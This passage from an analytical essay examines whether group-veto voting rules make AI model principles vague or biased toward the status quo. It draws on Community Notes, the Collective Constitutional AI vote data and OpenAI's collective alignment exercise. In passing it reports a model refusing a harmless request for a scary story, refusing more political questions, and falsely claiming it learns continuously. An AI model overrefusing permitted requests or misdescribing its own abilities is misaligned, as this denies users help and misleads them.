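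These results are compatible with a rule that loses some notes and improves the rest. But Bertani and colleagues did not look at subjects, and their baseline of 84 percent was far stricter than a simple majority. X publishes the ratings, so researchers could select notes that experts consider accurate and count how many each rule would publish on each subject. That would largely separate the effect of the subject from the effect of bad notes.

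### Links on Facebook

*Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) used data on 70 million links shared on Facebook to examine what would happen if a platform ranked links by bridging, meaning approval from people who usually disagree. It found that a simple version could improve the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking but also push down links about controversial topics.

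A ranking that favors better websites may therefore still treat subjects unfairly. A good article about abortion may rank above a bad one and still rank below hundreds of good recipes. This is a problem when all topics compete for the same places, as they do when a developer fills a value specification by quota. Milli and colleagues suggest taking topic into account if a platform wants to keep a range of topics.

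In Community Notes, a note about a recipe does not displace one about abortion, because each note only has to reach a threshold. Notes on contested subjects still reach it less often, so competition for space does not fully explain the Facebook result.

### Movements for change

A rule that disfavors contested subjects may also disfavor people who want to change society, since their demands are usually controversial at first. *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) raises this objection to technologist Aviv Ovadya's proposal for social media feeds that favor bridging posts. Clyde fears that such feeds would treat disagreement as a problem to remove, and asks whether climate campaigners should have to soften alarming news to reach an audience. Clyde argues that extreme positions are sometimes necessary for progress.

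A group veto particularly disadvantages a movement once it has majority support, since a small movement loses under majority rule too. Suppose 20 percent of the public supports a principle that a model should treat animal suffering as morally important. The principle fails under either rule. Years later, it might have 85 percent support in a group that makes up half the public and 45 percent in the other half. Overall support is then 65 percent, but the principle's GAC is just 0.38. The veto delays its adoption until the less sympathetic group changes its mind, which may take decades or never happen.

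Community Notes also gives contributors a reason to conform. Before people can write notes, they must build a record of ratings that match the system's eventual verdicts. Someone whose judgments are unpopular on both sides will find this harder, however well-founded those judgments are.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that among political posts with proposed notes, those about equality, corruption, or freedom and human rights were the least likely to have a note published. A missing note could leave either a racist falsehood or a false claim by an equality campaigner uncorrected, so this finding doesn't show that the rule harms campaigns for equality. The study also could not examine deleted posts. People deleted a third of the posts that received a published note, compared with 15 percent of the others, so differences in how often people delete posts on each subject could account for some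 of the pattern.

Advocates of bridging reply that they want people to disagree in ways that leave room for understanding and cooperation, and that they are not trying to end conflict or move everyone to the center. They also point out that existing feeds are not neutral, since ranking posts by clicks and comments rewards outrage, a criticism Clyde shares. Some advocates concede that people on both sides may share a prejudice against a minority, so approval across groups cannot be the only test of what to promote.

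Another reply is that broad approval makes the surviving text more persuasive. DiResta (2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*) has supported Community Notes since 2022 as a way to reach people who would dismiss an official correction. If a movement's factual claims win approval from its opponents, they may do more for its cause than many posts that only supporters believe. However, while building an AI note writer for the 2026 elections, DiResta found that "consensus has its limits". *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) similarly argues that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarizing subjects.

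The evidence that bridging improves relations between the two sides is modest. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested alternative feeds on 9,386 social media users and found that the feeds reduced hostility toward political opponents by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. The bridging feeds used software to score how constructively posts were written, rather than whether both sides approved of them. Bertani and colleagues found that contributors to Community Notes divided less neatly into two camps after X changed its rule, but rated each other's notes more negatively. Other changes at X may have contributed to both trends.

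These replies work better for a social media feed than for a value specification. A campaigner whose post ranks low can post again tomorrow, but vetoing a principle leaves the model's default in place for every user. But the veto can also stop a movement's opponents from writing their views into the model, which matters most while the movement is still small.

### From factual notes to moral principles

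Community Notes is an imperfect guide to how a veto would affect a model's principles, partly because it deals with factual corrections. Experts can often check whether a rejected note was accurate, but they have no comparable way to establish whether a rejected principle on abortion was right. This makes it much harder to tell whether a veto removed a bad principle or merely an unpopular subject.

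Notes may also be more divisive than principles on the same subject. A note publicly corrects someone, often a political opponent. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71 percent of notes fell on their author's side of the main divide, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A principle can treat both sides alike by having the model recommend neither. Few notes about COVID and vaccines were published, but clear majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the Remesh process described earlier supported guidelines on how an AI assistant should discuss vaccines.

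But contested moral principles may fail more often than contested facts, especially when they require the model to take a side. A good source can sometimes settle a factual dispute, but it can't settle whether a model should help someone plan an assisted death. American notes that cited professional fact-checkers were published 21 percent of the time, well above the average.

Contributors to Community Notes choose which notes to rate, and many notes fail because too few people with different views have rated them. The organizer of a consultation can avoid this problem by making sure that every principle gets enough votes from each group, though that wouldn't resolve disagreement between the groups.

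Even the high publication rate for notes on AI and technology, 21.7 percent, is weak evidence that groups would agree on principles for AI. The keywords for this topic included "deepfake", so many of these notes may only have pointed out that an image was fake. People can agree that an image is fake and still disagree about what an AI model should refuse to do.

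## What the American public constitution contained and left out

Collective Constitutional AI provides the most direct evidence on a group veto over AI principles. In this 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to choose rules for a chatbot. They published the resulting constitution, the vote counts and several rejected proposals, and trained a model on the constitution.

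### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter produced a lot of nonsense. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements themselves to show what a usable one looked like. Seven of these were inspired by the constitution Anthropic was already using for its Claude models.

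Participants contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, and anything they considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. This left 275, so three quarters of the statements were removed before group-aware consensus (GAC) could reject any. The removed statements included proposals that the AI should report illegal activity and that people with criminal records should not be allowed to use it. The moderators had a good reason to remove these, since a chatbot's constitution could not have achieved either, but their judgment of what was feasible also limited how much change participants could ask for.

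Polis found two opinion groups. The published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than 1,002 because they come from the data before the researchers removed invalid participants. The mean GAC was 0.64, so support was generally wide. Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly the public split on each statement, without regard to groups:

polarization = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

A statement with 80 percent agreeing and 5 percent disagreeing scores 0.25, which was the median.

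The cut-off of 0.723 came from a quota, not from a view about how much agreement a principle needs. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and set the same number for the public one. They wanted a text of similar length because they did not know whether their training method would work with one of a very different length.

The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing two answers, which produced 75 principles. This editing made some of the text vaguer. One successful statement asked for balanced information on "both sides of the political spectrum". The researchers merged it with two others into a principle that referred to "all sides of a situation" and did not mention politics.

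At least one precise and popular demand was also dropped after the vote. In the released vote counts, 94 percent of one group and 97 percent of the other wanted the AI to cite its sources when possible. The GAC was 0.91, among the highest of any statement, yet none of the 75 principles requires citations. This may be because Huang and colleagues excluded statements about product capabilities, but neither opinion group blocked it.

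### Vague and precise principles

Several principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* give almost no guidance. For example, the AI system that compares answers should choose the one with "the most good qualities", or the one that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Other principles are fairly specific, such as that the model should ask for clarification when it doesn't understand a question, adapt to people with disabilities, and not let users talk it out of its rules by claiming that it is in "training mode".

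Anthropic's own constitution is also often vague, even though it did not have to pass a public vote. Several of its 58 principles are nearly identical requests for a harmless, ethical or polite answer. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (*C3AI*, 2025) cut a constitution of 58 principles to 15 and still got good results on safety tests, which suggests that a long list can contain a lot of repetition.

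But Anthropic's text also includes rules with careful limits. One bars the model from giving medical advice but allows general questions about biology and medicine. No public principle is qualified in this way. The 140-character limit on Polis statements partly explains this, since Anthropic's medical rule would not have fit.

Comparing statements on the same subject shows more clearly which wording people preferred. The table shortens the statements and uses the released approval rates.

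| Subject | Statement | First group | Second group | GAC | Reached 0.723 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Common good | Encourage it | 87% | 91% | 0.79 | Yes |
| Common good | Put it above individual preferences or rights | 57% | 62% | 0.35 | No |
| Sources | Cite them when possible | 94% | 97% | 0.91 | Yes |
| Sources | Always give references after each answer | 87% | 80% | 0.70 | No |
| Censorship | Be open and honest, and converse "without filter" | 82% | 89% | 0.73 | Yes |
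| Censorship | No censorship at all | 41% | 39% | 0.16 | No |
| Politics | Always give balanced information on both sides | 85% | 86% | 0.73 | Yes |
| Politics | Be careful about balancing both sides of controversial issues | 81% | 80% | 0.64 | No |

In the first three pairs, the less demanding statement won. Putting the common good above individual rights commits some people to a sacrifice, but encouraging it does not. The phrase "when possible" may have reassured people who thought references after every answer would be tiresome. But on political balance, the firmer statement did better.

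These pairs are only illustrations, and their wording differs in more than one way. They also do not show that ambiguity wins votes, since "Cite sources when possible" is fairly clear and probably did better because it requires less. Some platitudes also failed. "The AI should be kind" passed with 0.73, but "AI should be nice to the users" (0.71) and a statement that AI should always do the right thing (0.72) just missed the cut-off. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

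### The contested statements that failed

Huang and colleagues give two opposed statements, both of which they had written themselves, as examples of principles that failed for lack of consensus across the groups. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

The vote counts suggest instead that both statements failed because a large minority in each group disagreed or passed. The first statement won approval from 57 percent of one group and 62 percent of the other, and the second from 56 and 58 percent, so the groups barely differed on either.

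A simple majority would have accepted both, since total approval was 59 percent for the first and 57 percent for the second. The constitution would then have contained instructions to put the common good above individual liberty and to do the reverse. A separate majority vote on each statement can therefore produce a bolder but contradictory text. The actual constitution avoids this contradiction by encouraging "the common good between humans" in one principle and respect for human autonomy in another, without ranking them.

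The opening statements also allow a fairer test of the subject hypothesis, because the researchers labeled eight of the 21 "potentially controversial" in advance instead of judging controversy from the votes.

| Potentially controversial statement | Total approval | GAC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Respect non-Western perspectives | 84% | 0.69 |
| Protect free speech, even when content may be harmful or offensive | 73% | 0.53 |
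| Never endorse conspiracy theories | 72% | 0.51 |
| Support democracy | 66% | 0.44 |
| Put the common good above individual preferences or rights | 59% | 0.35 |
| Rectify historical injustices and systemic biases | 58% | 0.35 |
| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | 57% | 0.33 |
| Prioritize the needs of marginalized communities | 55% | 0.31 |

All eight statements missed the cut-off, although more than half of voters approved each one. Nine of the other 13 opening statements passed. This supports the view that the procedure removed contested subjects, but the level of the cut-off may matter more than the veto. The two groups' approval rates differed by at most seven percentage points on each of the eight statements, so neither group was blocking something the other strongly wanted.

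A subject can also stay in the constitution when one statement about it fails. The constitution includes an instruction not to expand on conspiracy theories, because a participant's statement combining them with misinformation and violence scored 0.80. The researchers' version, which failed, also covered "views commonly considered to be conspiracy theories", and some people may have wondered who would decide what those were.

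### How close the text stayed to Anthropic's

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public text puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often encourages good behavior rather than discouraging bad behavior. Participants seem to have written most of it without copying published principles, although one principle closely follows Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics.

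The overlap is weak evidence of status-quo bias. Almost any group would ask a chatbot to be honest and avoid cruelty, whatever the voting rule. Participants also saw 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Five of those seven reached the cut-off, compared with four of the other 14, but the researchers had deliberately made several of the 14 controversial.

The experiment also protected Anthropic's text less than a veto over amendments would have. The researchers trained the public model without Anthropic's constitution, so rejecting a proposal did not keep an existing principle in place. An idea from Anthropic's text had to win public approval like any other, and could be lost if nobody proposed it.

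The public constitution left out some of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's constitution contains four principles about avoiding harm or offense to people from non-Western or less industrialized backgrounds. The public text has no direct equivalent, although 84 percent of voters wanted the AI to respect non-Western perspectives. Anthropic also told its model not to offer medical advice. A similar public statement had 63 percent support but a GAC of only 0.39. The high bar for inclusion therefore removed restrictions that both Anthropic and most participants wanted.

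Whether this counts as status-quo bias depends on which default the public text is compared with. The text moved away from Anthropic's constitution, but leaving out a restriction on medical advice keeps the model closer to its behavior before training on any constitution. Huang and colleagues did not test a model trained on neither constitution, so we can't tell from their results how close the public model stayed to that behavior.

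### What the trained models did

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both were about the size of Claude Instant, a smaller, cheaper model Anthropic offered at the time. They did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful, and the difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant.

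The clearest difference was in social bias. The test gives a model a question without enough information to answer it and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. The public constitution's principle on disability may partly explain the especially large improvement in that category. Huang and colleagues describe the overall difference as clear but small.

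The public model's answers to political survey questions matched Americans' answers less closely than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model refused to answer more often, usually citing a reluctance to give subjective opinions. Its many principles on impartiality could plausibly explain these refusals. The two models did not differ measurably in which political groups they represented best.

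The public model was more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence could settle, though a reader who considers refusals bland might count its refusal here against the public constitution. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution said that it had no view. The principles on objectivity seem to have made the public model more willing to state facts but less willing to give political opinions.

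Even principles that look trivial changed the public model's behavior. One calls for the "least scary" response. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. In the vote counts, a statement that the AI should not scare younger users unless they ask had 71 percent approval but a GAC of 0.49. The final constitution therefore had the broad rule but not the exception for young users who ask for a scary story.

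Another vague principle, which favors responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", produced a misleading answer. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as learning continuously. The other model correctly said that its knowledge did not change during conversations. Participants may have wanted a model that admits and corrects errors, but the wording also rewarded a model for merely sounding as if it improves.

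The researchers designed these questions to bring out differences between the models, so the examples do not show how often such differences occur in ordinary use. They do suggest that even a vague or uncontroversial principle can change a model's behavior. The change can be large and can differ from what most voters had in mind.

The training may have made the public constitution look less influential than it could have been. Both models were trained on the same user requests, even though some public principles had little to do with them. Huang and colleagues call this "likely a mistake". A principle about disability access, for example, can have little effect if few training requests involve access.

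The positive wording of the public text may have been another obstacle. Kyrychenko and colleagues tested 185 principles from several sources, including the 20 public statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. For each principle, a language model chose between two answers in 1,800 conversations, and the researchers compared its choices with people's. The model's choices matched people's better when the principle was worded positively than when it was worded negatively. But when the researchers trained models on a constitution, the models followed the negative principles better. If this also applies to Anthropic's training method, a constitution that mostly encourages good behavior could change a model less than its text suggests.

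None of these results isolates the effect of a group veto. One model used a text written by a developer and the other used a text chosen by the public, so they differed in who proposed the principles, who selected them and how. A public constitution chosen by total approval might have reduced bias and increased refusals just as much.

### The missing comparison with majority rule

Huang and colleagues selected principles that had broad support across groups, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the experiment as "a kind of rule by the majority". The released votes suggest that selecting by majority support would have produced much the same list.

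We can make a partial comparison using the first 100 submitted statements that survived moderation, including the researchers' 21 opening statements. More than half of voters approved 96 of the 100, but only 55 reached the GAC cut-off of 0.723. The cut-off therefore blocked 41 statements that a simple majority would have accepted, including all eight that the researchers had labeled potentially controversial.

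Almost all of this difference comes from how high the bar was set. If we choose the 55 statements with the highest total approval, 54 of them are also in GAC's selection. The remaining one is about simplifying complex issues, while GAC selects one about conversing "without filter". Both rules leave out the eight controversial statements. With lists of equal length, the group requirement made practically no difference to how vague or contested the selected statements were.

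This happened because the two groups voted alike. Their approval rates differed by more than ten percentage points on only seven of the 100 statements. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* that total approval does not show whether dissent is scattered or is the shared objection of a cohesive minority. A group veto is supposed to detect the shared objection. Most of the dissent on these 100 statements was spread across both groups, so a veto had little to detect.

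The other 175 statements could differ from the first 100. The lowest GAC was 0.04 among all 275 statements and 0.14 among the first 100, so some later proposals were even less popular with at least one group. People who joined later may also have proposed statements that divided the groups more sharply. The clustering may have missed a minority that would have objected strongly to some of the accepted principles.

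A full test would rank all 275 statements by total approval and by GAC, then take the same number of distinct ideas from each ranking. Coders who did not know which ranking a statement came from would rate how specific it was and how far it departed from Anthropic's constitution. They could use opinion polls from before the experiment to measure how contested each statement's subject was.

Researchers should also compare the original public statements before comparing the edited principles, because merging statements can remove details. For a second comparison, they could edit both lists by the same rules and train a model on each. If the lists were almost identical, however, training two models would cost a lot and mostly measure noise.

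Even the full test might reveal little about a more divided public. Many people answered the instruction to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot" by proposing good manners and general virtues. The groups would probably disagree more about how a model should discuss abortion, immigration or religious criticism. Researchers could use a consultation on those topics to see whether the veto blocked precise proposals that had strong overall support, or whether both rules still chose nearly the same text.

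Later projects have not provided this comparison. The Collective Intelligence Project's account of Community Models does not report what majority rule would have selected. The organization now recommends starting with specific situations where existing models fail. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest showing participants examples of model behavior and asking them to judge specific cases.

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project was more concrete. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts that people could reasonably want answered differently, and explained their choices. Three of the answers represented different realistic opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Applying majority rule and a group veto to rankings like these would show which answers each rule favors, even when people agree on the general principle.

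## What guides a model where its principles are vague or silent

When a group vetoes a principle about abortion, the model's answers on the subject depend on the default outcome. The same can happen when a principle passes only in a vague form. A bland specification can therefore bias the model toward the status quo, even if no group wanted to keep the model as it was.

In the earlier example, three opinion groups approve "appropriate caution" with settings of 25, 40 and 60 in mind, while the model's current setting is 30. During training, an AI judge picks the more appropriately cautious of two answers. If the developer built the judge from an earlier version of the same model, the judge may favor the level of caution it has already learned, and the setting will stay near 30. An inconsistent judge can have the same effect. If it picks the more cautious answer about half the time, the rewards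 largely cancel out and training hardly changes the setting.

Vague principles don't always preserve the default, though. The American public constitution's preference for the "least scary" response led a model to refuse a request for a scary story. Whether a vague text changes anything depends on who or what interprets it.

### What fills the gap, and who benefits

The developer's existing text is the most visible default. If it stays in force when a new principle fails to pass, the developer and everyone who already liked the text benefit. Critics can at least read and quote it. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final version.

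OpenAI also wants the preamble of its *Model Spec* (2025) to help settle ambiguous cases. One of the preamble's three goals is to keep the company's license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. On a divisive subject, where any clear answer will anger someone, that goal could favor the answer least likely to cause trouble for OpenAI.

Where the specification doesn't cover a subject, the model falls back on patterns in its training data. This default favors people who publish a lot in languages the data covers well. It's also the hardest default to challenge, because it isn't written down and nobody can identify who chose it.

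Human raters may guide a model too where its principles are silent, since many developers also train models on people's choices between answers. These choices can restore a rule that a veto blocked. In the invented vote on jokes about religion, the smaller group vetoed a rule that 66 percent of participants wanted. Suppose the developer then hires raters from the same public, and their judgments match the vote. About two thirds will prefer a refusal to a joke, and the model will learn to refuse. The smaller group can't block this, because it has no veto over ratings.

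Businesses and users can also fill the gap. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on its models, and from users. These parties decide whatever the root rules leave open. If a principle fails and nothing replaces it, a tutoring company can impose its own policy on abortion questions in its app. Silence also benefits users who know how to ask for a different answer more than those who accept the first reply.

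The last possible guide is the AI model that interprets the principles during training. It represents no constituency, so its interpretation benefits whichever groups happen to share it.

### How AI judges read the same rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI judges disagree about whether a response follows a rule. It used 56 stand-alone rules adapted from principles in Anthropic's 2023 constitution, such as one requiring a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied.

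For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. One required the response to recognize a right to universal equality, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

These figures may make the judges look more divided than they are. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual verdict 13 percent of the time, at least one would do so in about half of all conversations. Many conversations also have nothing to do with equality, so the judges may only have disagreed about whether a recipe can comply with a rule that doesn't apply to it. During training, the judge normally compares two answers, which may be easier than judging one on its own.

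The judges' leanings matter more to who benefits. He et al. took cases where following a rule's literal words (a narrow reading) and following its purpose (a broad reading) gave opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict each judge reached without instructions. All five judges leaned toward broad readings overall, but most of them read the rules on toxicity and racism and on offending non-Western traditions narrowly, and the rules on existential risk and on life and liberty broadly. An opinion group that approved a rule against racism might therefore get less than it expected, while one that approved a rule about human survival might get more.

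Giving the judges a method of interpretation reduced their disagreement. He and colleagues took the five rules that divided the judges most and tested 12 strategies adapted from legal interpretation, such as reading every rule narrowly. On all five rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no strategy. How much the strategies helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The choice of strategy also favors some groups over others. If the developer tells every judge to read "avoid harm" broadly, the verdicts may become more consistent, but the group that wanted a cautious model gets the result it wanted.

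Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. For this test, the researchers simulated 12 interpreters by giving a single judge model each of the 12 strategies in turn. They measured disagreement as entropy:

entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Here p is the share of interpreters who find that a response complies, and q is the share who don't. The score is 0 when all 12 agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter gives a score of about 0.41. Another model rewrote the five rules with the highest entropy, and the researchers tested the new versions on 5,000 other conversations. The table shortens the wording.

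| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
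| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by between 72 and 95 percent, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A soup recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but readers could disagree about whether it opposes torture. Some of the added clarity therefore probably came from weaker requirements. A model that never promoted torture already satisfies the new rule, so a rewrite that removes ambiguity can also preserve the model's default behavior.

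The last two rewrites are harder to explain, because "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" does not seem much clearer than the original. The single judge model may have produced the same verdict consistently for the new phrase. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that verdicts match what the rule's drafters intended. Courts can consult records of legislative debates to find out what lawmakers meant, but Constitutional AI has no equivalent record.

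### Combining principles into a decision

A judge with a list of principles also has to decide what to do when they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied this using principles that language models had inferred from people's choices between pairs of answers. They tested how well a list of up to 30 such principles could reproduce other choices by people, and applied each list in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, a model decided which answer each principle favored, and the answer favored by more principles won.

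Across three datasets and six setups, the two methods picked the same answer 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for two coin flips. Suppose one answer is short and polite but contains an error, and the other is long, blunt and correct. If the list asks for brevity, politeness and accuracy, counting favors the first answer two to one. A language model may choose the second by giving accuracy the most weight, although nothing in the list ranks accuracy first.

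Clifford and colleagues also compared how different models read single principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favored 73 percent of the time. A single model agreed with itself 81 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement between models would therefore appear even with a single model, and switching models adds about eight percentage points.

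After the researchers filtered out weak principles and had a model rewrite mediocre ones, agreement between the two methods of applying a list rose from 73 to 78 percent. The methods also became about equally accurate at predicting people's choices, at 66 percent for the language model and 65 percent for counting. A developer could therefore justify either method by its accuracy, but the choice would noticeably change the resulting model because the methods still picked different answers more than a fifth of the time.

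These principles were inferred rather than voted on by the public, so the percentages do not transfer directly to a specification that opinion groups have approved. Ranking may be a bigger problem there, because people often agree that two values matter but disagree about which matters more. A strict approval rule therefore tends to keep both values without ranking them. In 2023, Americans' statements for and against putting the common good above individual liberty both missed the cut-off, while milder principles in favor of each value passed. The judge then has to decide which value takes priority.

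Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. Because this tie-breaker is explicit, anyone can object to it, but it favors people who consider a refusal safer than a mistake over people who needed the help.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

In 2025, OpenAI gathered public views on its Model Spec, which stays in force unless the company changes it. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries and were originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. They ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts without seeing the Spec. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal* that the prompts came from parts of the Spec that people could plausibly consider subjective, such as those on fairness, empathy and political manipulation. The existing text therefore determined much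 of what participants could comment on.

To compare the public's rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech, specifically political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

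The 80 percent agreement between the model's rankings and people's suggests that most of the Spec survived because people liked it, not because of status-quo bias. However, OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so its rankings might have matched people's fairly often without the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

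OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people wanted the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The automated results could also change with the model used as ranker, so the proposals depended partly on who or what interpreted the responses.

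OpenAI's own account separates changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec's principles already supported. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, gives the outcome on three subjects. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same decisions.

| Subject | Participants' view | OpenAI's decision |
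|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | The Spec's wording left its limits unclear | Adopted a clarification |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many wanted more of it | Refused, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Deferred for more research and product work |

The adopted change made the text more precise on a contested subject. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content", where "general" could describe the topic or the audience. The new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", even if it concerns a particular politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, improvements from the exercise entered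 the Spec on September 12, 2025, about two weeks after the company published the results.

The participants' view on erotica matched a position OpenAI already intended to take. The existing product therefore prevailed as the default over the company's stated aim.

Neither summary gives percentages for the two requests that OpenAI turned down or postponed, so we can't tell whether a majority supported them or support came from every opinion group. Participants did not vote on the final proposals. OpenAI made the decision in an internal review, where it also considered its safety policy, product plans, and risks that do not show up in people's reactions to single answers.

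OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. A person ranking one persuasive message sees a useful answer but doesn't see a campaign that sends a different message to each of ten million voters. However, OpenAI both wrote the text and judged the argument, and no opinion group could overrule it. It was also less willing to change rules higher in the Spec's order of authority. Users can override low-level guidelines for themselves but not root rules, so the public had the least influence on the rules that bind users most. Many root rules concern catastrophic harm, which is a reason to be careful about changing them.

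The exercise had no formal group veto, but disagreement among participants still tended to keep the existing wording in force, because OpenAI focused on preferences they shared and left their disputes for future research.

### Losing the criteria that conflict

CoVal, a dataset from the same participants, can show what a search for compatible views leaves out. Participants rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt and could write their own. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, some of them contradictory, for 986 prompts. For the core version, Hitzig and colleagues used a language model and human review to narrow these to at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

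One prompt is whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The full version includes both a request for a clear, one-sided stance and a request to stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming. The core version is a request for thorough pros and cons. The search for compatible criteria produced a balanced answer here, although some participants had wanted the model to take a side.

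In another prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some criteria call for a clear moral objection, and another calls for a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds. The core version includes neither, but it requires the model to challenge the stereotype and warn of the legal risks, so it is far from bland. Whatever trains or interprets the model will determine how much it moralizes.

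Removing the conflicts hardly affected how well the criteria predicted the crowd's overall ranking of new answers. The full version matched the order of 75 percent of answer pairs, and the core version matched 76 percent. But this test compares both versions with an average of everyone's rankings, so it could easily miss a loss that matters to a small group. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

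### Neutrality by decision and by accident

A model that presents both sides of the abortion debate may be following an approved rule or a tendency left over from earlier training. Suppose every opinion group approves the principle "give the main positions and recommend none". The developer can train the model on this rule and test whether it complies. Now suppose the groups consider one principle favoring abortion rights and one opposing them, neither wins approval, and nobody proposes neutrality. The model may still give the same balanced answer because of its earlier training. The difference may only appear when the developer builds the next model from new data. An approved rule would still require balance, but a tendency from training can disappear even if nobody proposed a change.

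OpenAI writes objectivity into its Spec as a default, which a user can override only with an explicit instruction, such as a request for the case for one side. The 2025 Spec uses political debate to explain why it contains such defaults. A model could work out from broader principles how to balance neutrality against helping a user explore ideas, but doing so in every conversation would be impractical and make its behavior less predictable.

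In 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". It reported that its staff could often reach real consensus, especially when they described the trade-offs precisely. Colleagues at one company probably disagree less than the public does, so this is weak evidence about opinion groups. Still, it suggests that people with different views can agree on precise text.

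Anthropic deliberately leaves more to Claude's judgment by preferring broad principles, but Claude may still answer a particular dispute in a way that nobody at the company has considered. If a contested principle failed to pass at Anthropic, Claude would presumably reason from the broader principles that remained. A model that follows OpenAI's Spec would look first for a written default or an instruction from the business or user.

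OpenAI still invites public feedback on the Spec, and its staff still approve the changes. Its release notes list three updates after September 2025, the latest in August 2026, on subjects such as mental health, teenagers and false premises. The notes do not link any of these changes to another public consultation.

Even deliberate neutrality requires someone to decide which questions are open. Most people would not want a model to give both sides equal weight on whether the moon landing happened, but OpenAI's participants and its Spec differed on how to criticize conspiracy theories. Under a cross-faction veto, an opinion group could block a rule telling the model to refute a conspiracy theory the group believes. If the model then presented both sides, it would do so because of the veto or its earlier training, even if the evidence had settled the question.

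## Rules that keep the veto but limit vagueness and deadlock

A developer who wants to keep a group veto can make it harder to use or change what people vote on. Vagueness and deadlock need separate remedies, because limiting vetoes won't make anyone write more precisely, and scoring texts for clarity won't help when no text on a subject wins approval.

| Fault | Remedy | How far anyone has tried it |
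|---|---|---|
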